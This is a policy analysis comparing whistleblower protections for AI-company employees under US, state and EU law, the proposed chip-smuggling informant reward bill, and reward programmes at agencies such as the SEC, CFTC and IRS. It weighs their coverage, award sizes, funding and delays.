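In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much broader draft law on AI. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including its complaint procedure and remedies. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law or regulations, omitting that Act's categories for security lapses and failures to respond to danger.

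The effect is less certain because Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the statute for federal civil servants, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court could conclude that the section protects AI employees who report such dangers too. A company could reply that the civil service statute only concerns disclosures by federal employees and applicants, so the reference adds no protection for its own staff. DLA Piper's summary of the section mentions only violations. Few engineers would want to risk their jobs on an uncertain protection, so legislators who want to protect reports of lawful dangers should do so explicitly.

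The draft would also make more conduct illegal. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and follow them, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. An employee could then report a breach of these duties as a federal violation. But DLA Piper notes that the duties would expire after three years. The whistleblower protection in Section 113 has no expiry date, but unless Congress renewed the duties, much of the conduct it was meant to help employees report would no longer be a federal violation.

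The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), presents the draft as a way to turn leading state protections into national standards. It would help employees in states with weak laws. The effect in California is less clear, because the draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to all industries, but SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers that break no law might not. Supporters of that protection could argue that it regulates employment, not model development.

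Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The draft's safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that could reach the House floor in December. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's audits, penalties and emergency powers but mentions no whistleblower terms, so Section 113 is best treated as a proposal from the June draft.

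### How many people should the laws cover?

AIWI's most serious criticism of the federal bill is that it would not fully protect people who test models for outside organisations. A frontier developer may let an independent evaluator examine a model before release, and the evaluator's researchers may notice that the developer published only the favourable results. The developer neither employs nor pays these researchers. If they reported the omission, the bill would apparently stop their own organisation from firing them, but it would not stop the developer from ending the partnership or demanding that someone else do the work.

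Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under it, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later added subsidiaries to the law. Legislators writing AI laws could avoid the same mistake by naming evaluators from the start.

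The main argument for narrower laws is that they protect trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a statute protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights or research secrets by hiring one of its employees. Public disclosures could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. Bullock and Arnold therefore approve of letting reports of danger go only to government officials and people inside the company.

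Narrow laws are also easier to pass. LawAI thinks SB 53 was drafted to minimise controversy, and Bullock and Arnold note that Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the commentator Dean Ball reacted favourably to it, though both usually prefer light regulation. An anti-retaliation rule doesn't delay a product or require a company to do anything new.

The trade-secret argument supports limits on what people may disclose and to whom. It doesn't justify SB 53 protecting a safety researcher but not a data-centre engineer when both give the same information to the Attorney General in confidence. An evaluator who reports to a regulator reveals no more than an employee would. A law could therefore protect many more people while keeping strict limits on who receives their reports.

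Gitau and colleagues also object that the federal bill would not fine a company for retaliating. A company that lost a retaliation case would pay only what the bill entitles the whistleblower to, which might be a small expense for a frontier developer. Gitau and colleagues propose fines based on worldwide revenue and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate. The bill also doesn't cover reports of violations of state AI laws, although states have passed most US AI safety rules. A Californian who reported a breach of SB 53 could still use section 1102.5, but not the federal bill's remedies.

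### Who receives the reports, and can they act?

Under SB 53, employees can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks SB 53. The law doesn't specifically empower anyone to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous but lawful model. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents, but SB 53 doesn't list it among the recipients to whom reports are protected. A covered employee would therefore be safer reporting a lawful danger to the Attorney General.

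The AI Whistleblower Protection Act names many recipients for reports but doesn't set up a reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office, although LawAI recommends that any federal bill include one. The Department of Labor would investigate retaliation against the employee, not the danger she reported. Members of Congress could hold hearings, and prosecutors could act if they found a crime. If the company had broken no law, the employee might keep her job, but there might be no federal agency with clear authority to reduce the risk, even a serious one.

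The Great American AI Act draft would go further by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, order an extra audit of a large developer. A credible tip could prompt such an audit. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", so officials could act on some of the most urgent reports before anyone was hurt.

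The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of any body now receiving reports. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require safety measures, restrict sales in the EU and impose fines. It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to use these powers on many tips. Ganz and Koch argue that any agency receiving such reports needs ready access to AI experts, since officials who can't assess a technical disclosure are unlikely to act on it.

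Ganz and Koch also want deadlines for authorities to respond to reports. The EU directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. SB 53's monthly updates apply only to reports made inside a company, and the federal bill's 180-day period applies to complaints about retaliation. Neither requires an official to answer someone who has reported a dangerous model. The lack of a required answer could discourage reporting, since many whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's dataset had doubted that anyone would act.

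None of the laws and bills in the table pays an award. California can make an employer that retaliates against an employee pay her a penalty, and the federal bill would double her back pay, but neither would give anything to someone who reported a serious violation and suffered no retaliation. Gitau and colleagues come closest to proposing a reward. They suggest that whistleblowers' shares could vest early, and compare this to the SEC's programme. For now, an employee of an AI developer can earn an award only if the conduct she reports also breaks a law with its own reward programme, for example by misleading investors.

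| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Who can report | Dangers that break no law | Outside recipients | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | Employees | Not covered | Government agencies | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Only catastrophic risks | State Attorney General; federal authorities | None |
| New York Labor Law 740 | In force | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Covered if substantial and specific | Public bodies, usually after telling the employer | None |
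| Illinois's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees | Covered if substantial and specific | Government agencies | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 87, and Whistleblower Directive | In force since August 2026 for AI Act infringements | Most people with a work-related connection | Partly covered, through broad duties to manage risk | AI Office; national authorities; the public in some cases | None |
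| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Current and former employees and contractors | Covered if the company fails to respond appropriately; security lapses also covered | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | Draft, since split into separate bills | Current and former employees and contractors | Unclear | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | None |

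## How would the US chip-smuggling bill pay informants?

Export controls may become the first AI-related rules with their own reward programme. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (S.1473) would pay people who tell the Department of Commerce about illegal exports. The bill covers all the export controls that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, but its sponsors wrote it mainly to stop AI chip smuggling. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill, estimates in *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* (2026) that smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into China.

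The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the latest action as the House holding the bill "at the desk", which means it has not gone to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text of the House's own version, H.R.6322, by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

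In June, Representative Tom Kean, who introduced the House version, also proposed adding the programme to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The day before, a coalition of policy analysts had asked Congress to put five export-control measures into the same bill, but rewards for informants were not among them (FDD Action, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House had passed its defence bill by late July, according to House Republicans (2026), though this doesn't mean that it accepted Kean's amendment. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate a final version, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

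### Who could claim an award

Suppose a bookkeeper at an electronics reseller in Malaysia finds that servers her company bought for a local data centre were sent on to China. Under the Senate's text she could claim an award, because informants need not be American or work for the violator. She would be ineligible if she were personally on one of three US lists of people under sanctions or export restrictions, but working for a listed company would not exclude her. The text also excludes federal employees acting within the scope of their duties.

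Her information would have to be original, in much the same sense as in the SEC's programme, so an engineer who took a chip apart and worked out who had made it might also qualify. But if the bookkeeper told the Malaysian police first, and they alerted Commerce before she did, she might lose her claim because Commerce would already have the information from another source. The U.S. House's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* avoids this problem by making an exception for informants who were the original source.

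An informant could report through a secure website or anonymously, including through a lawyer, although the Commerce Department could require her name before paying her. She would have to declare under penalty of perjury that her information was true. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if it was, to open a formal investigation. It would also have to update her at least every 90 days, which is more than SB 53 or the AI Whistleblower Protection Act requires of officials who receive a report. The updates could leave out anything that might compromise an investigation.

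If Commerce fined the company, it could pay her 10–30% of the money it collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful her information was. The Senate's text sets no minimum fine, so a small case could earn an award, but it says only that Commerce "may" pay, so she could get nothing. The House version makes awards mandatory, but only for fines above $1 million. Someone who knows about a large shipment would do better under the House version, because she would be entitled to at least 10%.

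Neither version deals well with a tip that leads to a seizure but no fine. The Senate's text lists forfeited property among the results the programme should reward, but bases awards solely on fines. If agents seized $50 million of chips and never collected a fine, the informant would apparently get nothing.

Both versions restrict awards for people who got their information through certain compliance, audit and accounting roles. These people can claim an award if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm. Otherwise they must raise the problem inside the company and wait 120 days. The harm from chip smuggling is mainly to national security, so many of these people would probably have to wait, and the chips could reach China long before the 120 days are over.

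The same restriction and exceptions apply to people who got their information by committing a crime. IAPS thinks these exceptions may be too broad, since they could let someone who stole documents claim an award after telling her supervisor and waiting.

The Senate's text doesn't mention informants who took part in the smuggling. If the bookkeeper had falsified the invoices herself, Commerce could still pay her, unless it decided that she had obtained her information by committing a crime. Nothing in the text would protect her from prosecution. Before reporting, she would have to consider that prosecutors could use her confession even if Commerce refused to pay her.

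An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court without first complaining to the Department of Labor. If she won, her remedies would be much like those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including reinstatement and double back pay. The Senate's text defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to Commerce, so a company might be able to fire an employee who had told only her manager. The House version explicitly protects that employee and also bans employers from impeding contact with Commerce. Neither version would help the bookkeeper much, because an American court would struggle to make a Malaysian reseller rehire her.

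The table compares the Senate's text with the version Kean proposed for the defence bill.

| Term | Senate-passed text | Kean's June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Award | Optional | Mandatory for qualifying tips |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Violations before the law takes effect | Not addressed | Covered if the report comes afterwards |
| Cases that other federal agencies bring | Not addressed | Award at Commerce's discretion |
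| People on the Entity List, which restricts exports to those it names | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Updates to the informant | At least every 90 days | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 days |
| Employees who report only inside the company | Protection unclear | Protected |
| Money the fund keeps at the end of the year | Enough for outstanding awards | $100 million, or more if pending awards require it |

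### Would the fines pay for the programme?

IAPS argues that BIS badly needs better information. Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The violation came to light only when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart. People at the front companies could presumably have revealed it much earlier.

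In March 2025, Singaporean authorities arrested three people over the alleged smuggling of $390 million of AI servers, after an anonymous tip. IAPS takes this as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. But the tipster came forward without the bill's reward programme, so the case doesn't show that a reward would lead more people to do so.

Some smuggling tips can already earn money from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which pays for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations. But FinCEN can pay only if the Treasury or the Department of Justice acts, so a civil penalty from BIS alone doesn't count. A separate programme would cover those cases.

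A sceptic could object that BIS already has more leads than it can investigate. IAPS expects insiders to supply better leads, with documents and context that save investigators time, and notes that BIS received a 23% budget increase for 2026. The time saving is plausible for individual cases, but Commerce would have to open a formal investigation into every credible report, and any money from those cases would arrive only after it collected a fine. The programme could therefore strain BIS in the first years even if it worked well later.

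Fines would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay for awards and for running the programme. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, the fund would also pay for BIS's other enforcement work. IAPS argues that the programme would probably bring in more than it cost. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks that have each made deals worth more than $100 million. If BIS could collect the maximum fine for one such deal, it would bring in more than its entire 2025 budget of $191 million.

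Awards would never exceed the fund's income, because each would be a share of a fine that BIS had already collected. What remained might not be enough to pay the staff, however. IAPS reports that annual export penalties since 2011 have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million, and suggests that this income would let the programme grow within a year or two. But the fund would only receive fines from cases that began with or depended on an informant's report, so it might never receive most of that money.

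If a fifth of the penalties in a median year came from such cases, the fund would receive $5.8 million and have $4.1–5.2 million left after awards. The remainder might support a small office, but it would add less than 3% to BIS's 2025 budget. In the worst year on record, the fund would have received less than half a million dollars.

These figures are probably too high, because the annual totals include criminal penalties. The fund would receive fines only from actions that the Secretary of Commerce brings, whereas the Department of Justice prosecutes smugglers. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that prosecutors recently charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, but even a conviction in that case might add nothing to the fund.

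One very large fine could still pay for the programme many times over. After a 30% award, a $1 billion fine would leave $700 million, or about 24 times the median year's penalties. But the Senate's text would send any money the fund didn't need that year to the Treasury, except money for outstanding awards, so the office couldn't save a windfall for lean years. Kean's $100 million reserve would let it do so, but would take more than three median years to fill, even if every penalty came from a tip. The claim that the programme would pay for itself is therefore reasonable if it means that the government would recover its costs over a decade or so, but much weaker if it means that the office would have a steady budget.

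IAPS also worries that BIS might pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the proceeds on enforcement generally. IAPS recommends limiting the fund to awards and the programme's core functions, but the Senate kept the broader clause.

### What two cases would pay

TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, according to IAPS. If BIS collected all of it, the informant would receive $100 million at 10% or $300 million at 30%. Under the Senate's text, two people who reported jointly would split the award equally. The programme pays only individuals, so the firm that took the chip apart might not qualify, but the analysts who did the work might.

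The servers in the Singapore case were worth $390 million, so the maximum US fine for a sale of that value would be $780 million and the award $78–234 million. But FDD Action notes that smugglers have acquired some chips through shell companies in other countries. Suppose the buyer was a shell company with $500,000 left in its account. Even if BIS collected all of that, the award would be only $50,000–150,000. If the company was insolvent and BIS collected nothing, the informant would get nothing, however good her evidence was. A large balance in the fund wouldn't help her, because the award is a percentage of what BIS collects from that violator.

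IAPS acknowledges that small foreign resellers often can't pay and that BIS may need diplomatic help to reach them, but says many potential violators are large server builders and distributors with a substantial American presence. The bill also applies to anyone who "caused a violation", so the bookkeeper might have a better chance of an award if she could show that a wealthy supplier had ignored obvious warning signs. If she knew only that her own employer was a front, she would have little chance of an award, even though her information would be valuable.

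### Why safety violations are harder to reward

A smuggled shipment has a date, a destination and usually an invoice, and investigators can check whether it needed a licence and had one. The maximum fine rises with the value of the goods, so the largest shipments can produce the largest awards. Most failures to assess an AI model properly are harder to prove and to value in money.

Suppose a law requires a developer to assess whether its model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and an engineer reports that the testers spent three days on work that needed three weeks. The company did assess the model, and it could probably find experts to call the assessment adequate. A regulator might spend years proving a violation or settle for a small sum. A rushed test also has no sale price on which to base the fine.

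A standard that protects employees can be too vague to justify paying them rewards. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an engineer would be protected if she reasonably believed that her employer had not responded appropriately to a danger. But before a regulator could pay her a share of a fine, it would have to prove that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the company might not have understood beforehand what counted as appropriate.

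The engineer could also lose her award if her report prevented harm. The export bill covers attempted violations, so a tip that stops a shipment at the port can still lead to a fine. But if the engineer's report persuaded the company to redo its tests before releasing the model, there might be no fine for her to share.

Some AI rules are closer to export controls because a regulator could establish violations fairly easily. Examples are training a model above a computing threshold without declaring it and missing a deadline for reporting an incident. Legislators could start by offering awards for tips about these violations, if they also set fines high enough to make the awards worthwhile. But a company could declare every model and meet every deadline while still testing its models badly, and an employee who reported the bad tests could not claim an award.

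## What have reward programmes in other industries paid and recovered?

The 10–30% award in the chip-smuggling bill follows programmes that US financial regulators have run since 2011. Older American schemes pay people who expose fraud against the government, tax evasion and pollution at sea, and newer ones cover dangerous cars and price-fixing. Their published totals show the sums authorities ordered or collected in cases where an informant helped, but not how much of this wrongdoing the authorities would have found anyway or how much other wrongdoing the fear of being reported prevented.

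| Scheme | What it covers | Informant's share | Smallest case that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the US government | 15–30% of the recovery | No minimum |
| SEC | Securities violations | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Violations in futures and other derivatives markets | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million |
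| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Unpaid US taxes | 15–30% of the money collected | More than $2 million in dispute |
| FinCEN (proposed rule) | Money laundering and sanctions violations | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million |
| Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships | Illegal discharges and false records | Up to half the fine | No minimum |
| US vehicle-safety programme | Hidden defects and late recalls | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million |
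| US antitrust rewards | Price-fixing and similar crimes | 15–30% of the criminal fine | Fine of at least $1 million |
| Ontario Securities Commission | Securities violations | 5–15% of sanctions, up to C$5 million | Sanctions of at least C$1 million |
| HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) | Unpaid British taxes | 15–30% of the extra tax collected | At least £1.5 million collected |

### Private lawsuits on the government's behalf

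Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, during the Civil War, to stop contractors from cheating the army. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, an arrangement called qui tam. Congress cut the rewards in 1943 and raised them again in 1986. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money now owes three times the government's losses, plus penalties.

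A whistleblower files her lawsuit under seal, so the company doesn't learn of it while the Department of Justice investigates. If the department joins the lawsuit, it takes over the case and she usually gets 15–25% of the recovery. If it declines, she can continue alone and get 25–30%. An SEC informant can't pursue the case herself if the agency ignores her tip. Some defendants argue that these whistleblower lawsuits, known as qui tam, are unconstitutional because they let private people enforce public law.

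According to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act reached a record $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, bringing the total since 1986 to more than $85 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 lawsuits that year, up from 980 the year before. More than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion came from whistleblowers' lawsuits, some of them filed many years earlier. If the government collected all of it, the whistleblowers' share would be about $0.8–1.6 billion. The SEC awarded whistleblowers about $60 million in the same year.

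The record total for False Claims Act recoveries in fiscal year 2025 may not last. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) warns that it includes large unpaid judgments under appeal, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025* reports that 43% of the qui tam recoveries, or about $2.3 billion, came from lawsuits the government had not joined. The Janssen verdict accounts for about 70% of that amount, so the figure may overstate how successful whistleblowers are on their own.

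More than $5.7 billion of the year's total concerned health care, which federal programmes pay for on a huge scale. The act could also apply to an AI developer that sells to the government, since the department pursues contractors who knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements. An engineer might already be able to sue if her company lied to a federal agency about how well it protected a system it had sold. She would have no claim if the same lie appeared only in a published safety report, because the act doesn't cover companies that deceive only the public.

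### Awards from financial and tax agencies

The SEC, CFTC and IRS bring the cases themselves and decide on awards afterwards. The IRS has had to pay for tips about large tax debts since Congress reformed its programme in 2006. In fiscal 2024, the IRS paid informants $123.5 million out of the $474.7 million it collected with their help. Its best-known award was $104 million in 2012 to Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who had helped clients evade tax.

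Congress created FinCEN's programme in 2020. According to Freshfields' *FinCEN's Whistleblower Program Takes Shape* (2026), FinCEN has accepted tips since then but can't pay awards until it issues a final rule. FinCEN proposed one in April 2026, with public comments due by 1 June. Under the proposal, awards would be mandatory in qualifying cases, and FinCEN would normally pay the full 30% if that came to $15 million or less. Informants who took part in the violation could still claim unless a court had convicted them of a crime.

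The proposed rule excludes forfeited property from the calculation, even though forfeiture often makes up much of the money in these cases. The Senate's chip-smuggling bill has the same weakness. By contrast, a pilot programme that the Department of Justice began in 2024 pays informants a share of forfeitures, but only if they weren't involved in the crime, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

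FinCEN's rule would also support enforcement of US restrictions on investing in certain Chinese technology companies, including AI developers. If FinCEN adopts it, someone at an investment fund could earn an award for reporting a forbidden AI investment. The offence would still be financial, and the informant would not have to show that the AI was dangerous.

### Why SEC awards fell and then recovered

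The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) reports awards of more than $255 million to 47 people, the third-highest annual total in the programme's history. In fiscal 2025 the total fell to about $60 million for 48 people. The SEC's report for that year gives no reason for the fall. The law firm Debevoise suggests closer scrutiny of claims, while Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026) points to a slowdown in enforcement, a 17% cut in staff and the new administration's priorities.

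None of these explanations is complete, because the number of people who received awards hardly changed. The average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million, a drop of more than three quarters. Even if the SEC had cut every award from 30% to the legal minimum of 10%, the average would have fallen by only two thirds. The most likely explanation is that few very large cases reached the end of the process that year. Staff shortages may have contributed if they held up the largest claims.

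Earlier totals also depended on a few people. According to National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026), the SEC awarded about $600 million in fiscal 2023, and one person received $279 million of it, nearly half. Because one old case can nearly double a year's total, the total is a poor measure of how the agency is treating informants in that year.

Payments fell less sharply than awards. The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million in fiscal 2025, almost three times what it awarded that year, because much of the money was for awards from earlier years.

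Awards then rose to more than $158 million for 65 people in fiscal 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) describes two of these awards, one of over $50 million in April and one of $20 million in June, which together made up more than two fifths of the total.

The recovery in awards may be brief, since the SEC can pay informants only after violators pay. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, the lowest figure since at least 2018. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) puts the total at about $860 million after leaving out money the SEC counted as satisfied in other cases. Even if informants had contributed to every case and every violator paid in full, awards of 10–30% of that smaller total would come to $86–258 million. The actual amount will probably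 be much lower, although informants can also earn awards from related cases that other authorities bring.

### Tips and refused claims

The number of tips is an even worse measure of success than the amount awarded. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and 27,000 in fiscal 2025, but the same two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000. Excluding the two people's tips also improves an informant's apparent odds of an award in fiscal 2025, from one recipient for more than 500 tips to one for about 310.

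Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips. The number of tips to the SEC fell slightly to about 26,000 in fiscal 2026, so any surge is not yet visible there. But two people were able to send thousands of tips a year, so an AI regulator should expect to sort through many reports that lead nowhere.

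Most people who claim an award don't get one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC refused 275 people, and about 15% of those who received a final decision were successful. Some claimants were refused because enforcement staff never received or used their information, and others because their information was not original or they had not provided it voluntarily. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly file baseless claims, and it banned five that year.

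The SEC can also grant an award that pays nothing. One whistleblower helped its staff understand complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved the investigators a great deal of time, but received no money because the SEC had collected none from the violator. The SEC has also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower delayed reporting unreasonably, and four because the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or profited from it.

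### How large awards strained the CFTC

The CFTC receives far fewer tips than the SEC, and its award totals are even more uneven. According to the CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026), it made 73 awards between 2014 and the end of 2025, worth more than $395 million. About half of this went to one person, who was awarded nearly $200 million in October 2021.

In fiscal 2025 the CFTC approved two awards worth $4.6 million in total, down from $42 million for 12 whistleblowers the year before (Schmitt, 2026, *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*). One advocate told Schmitt that the programme was "in crisis". The agency received 1,697 tips, only 47 fewer than in fiscal 2024, so a shortage of informants can't explain the decline.

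In September 2026 the CFTC announced ten awards worth more than $150 million (National Law Review, *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards*, 2026). By October the programme had awarded more than $580 million in cases with over $5.1 billion in sanctions (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards*, 2026). The 2021 award and the ten from September account for about 60% of the total awarded. In November the CFTC awarded another $11 million to 14 people (Claims Journal, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*, 2026).

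These awards strain the whistleblower office's budget because the CFTC pays for both from its Customer Protection Fund, which also covers customer education. The CFTC can normally add money to the fund only when the balance is $100 million or less. The law allows it to use money from further sanctions to cover an award that the fund can't pay, but this doesn't guarantee money for staff. A very large award could therefore leave the office unable to process other claims.

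Feller and Schweller argue that the programme's growth and success caused this funding crisis. Congress gave the office a temporary separate account for its expenses. The CFTC Office of Inspector General (2026) lists the account's expiry as one of the agency's main management challenges. The chip-smuggling fund could have the same problem, since it would also pay for both awards and staff. Legislators could avoid this by paying the staff from a separate permanent budget.

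### Years of waiting

CFTC informants wait an average of more than two and a half years between the deadline for claiming an award and the final order that grants it. The investigation and enforcement action come before that deadline, so the full wait from tip to award is much longer.

The CFTC attributes some of the delay to choosing the award percentage. Staff have had to analyse every factor that might raise or lower an award, even when the difference between 10% and 30% was small in dollars. They might also have to consult investigators or another agency. If they recommended less than 30%, the informant could contest the recommendation, which took more time.

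Since 16 October 2026, the CFTC has presumed that an informant should get the full 30% if that is $5 million or less. The presumption doesn't apply if she took part in the violation, delayed her report unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The CFTC can also pay less if her help was limited. It expects about 82% of successful claims to fall under the new rule, which would leave staff more time for the large ones. The SEC adopted a similar presumption in 2020 and reported a year later that the change had helped speed up claims.

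The new rule makes some small awards more generous than they need to be, but faster payment seems worth the extra money. A whistleblower who has lost her job may prefer a prompt award of 20% to an uncertain 30% several years later. Legislators writing AI safety rules could go further and fix the percentage for small awards in advance, so that no one would have to debate it.

The IRS is even slower, taking about 11 years on average from the original claim to pay its larger awards. Taxpayers can appeal, and the IRS generally pays the informant only once the taxpayer can no longer claim a refund. An employee at an AI company who expected to wait this long would probably give the reward little weight when deciding whether to risk her career.

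### Ships, cars and cartels

The schemes closest to AI safety deal with pollution, vehicle defects and secret agreements between companies. International rules require ships to treat oily waste before discharging it and to enter each discharge in a record book. Some crews pump untreated waste into the sea through a bypass called a magic pipe, then falsify the book. US prosecutors often can't charge a foreign ship for dumping in mid-ocean, but they can charge its operator for keeping a false record book in an American port. Under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, the judge may give up to half of the fine to people whose information led to the conviction.

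In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* found a "magic pipe", used to dump oily waste at sea illegally, and reported it to British authorities, who told the US Coast Guard. Princess Cruises agreed in 2016 to plead guilty and pay $40 million. A judge awarded the engineer $1 million, or 2.5% of the penalty. The maximum share a law allows can thus be a poor guide to what informants receive, especially when a judge has discretion over the award.

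AI regulators could use records as these prosecutors do, because it is much easier to prove that a test log was altered than that a test was inadequate. If the law requires accurate logs and sets a substantial fine for falsifying them, an engineer who reports a false log can earn an award without anyone having to decide what a good test would have been.

The US vehicle-safety programme rewards people who report breaches of safety duties, such as the duty to recall faulty cars promptly. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai fired him that year. In 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of $210 million. They paid $81 million of this in cash. The rest was money they would spend on safety improvements and amounts they would owe only if they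 broke the agreement. In November 2021 the agency awarded Kim more than $24 million, which was 30% of the cash and about 12% of the $210 million.

Kim received his award about five years after his report and dismissal. Congress created the programme in 2015, but the agency didn't issue final rules until December 2024. It paid Kim under the statute alone, which suggests that an agency can sometimes pay awards before it has detailed rules, though future informants still had little guidance on how to qualify.

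The Department of Justice's Antitrust Division began offering rewards in July 2025, in partnership with the US Postal Service. Before then it had relied mainly on leniency, which reduces or cancels punishment for participants who report a cartel. The programme uses the Postal Service's authority to pay for information about crimes that affect it, so a case needs some connection with the post. The division announced its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. An AI regulator without its own reward law might find a similar partner, but the partner's legal powers would limit which violations people could be rewarded for reporting.

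### South Korea, Canada and Britain

South Korea pays rewards for a wider range of safety reports than the United States does. A 2011 law protects people who report violations of hundreds of statutes on health, safety, the environment, consumer protection and competition. Informants inside an organisation can apply for a share of the fines and other public revenue that their reports bring in. One office, the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, handles these claims, so legislators can add a new safety law to the scheme without creating a separate reward programme.

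Korean rewards have been much smaller than the largest American ones. For years the commission capped each reward, at one stage at 3 billion won (roughly $2 million). Kim, a Korean who worked in Korea, received an American award about ten times that cap. Employees of multinational companies may therefore have good reason to report to whichever country pays best, even if another country is better placed to fix the problem.

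Canada's provinces regulate securities separately and have disagreed about rewards. Ontario's regulator began offering them in 2016 and announced its first awards in 2019, totalling C$7.5 million for three people. Quebec's regulator also opened a whistleblower programme in 2016 but decided to offer confidentiality and protection without payment.

Ontario's percentages are half those in the United States, but it pays awards of up to C$1.5 million even if the regulator never collects the sanction. This would have helped the SEC informant whose award was worth nothing, and would help someone who exposed a chip smuggler whose shell company had no money left. However, the regulator then has to find the money elsewhere, and Ontario pays larger awards only from what it has collected.

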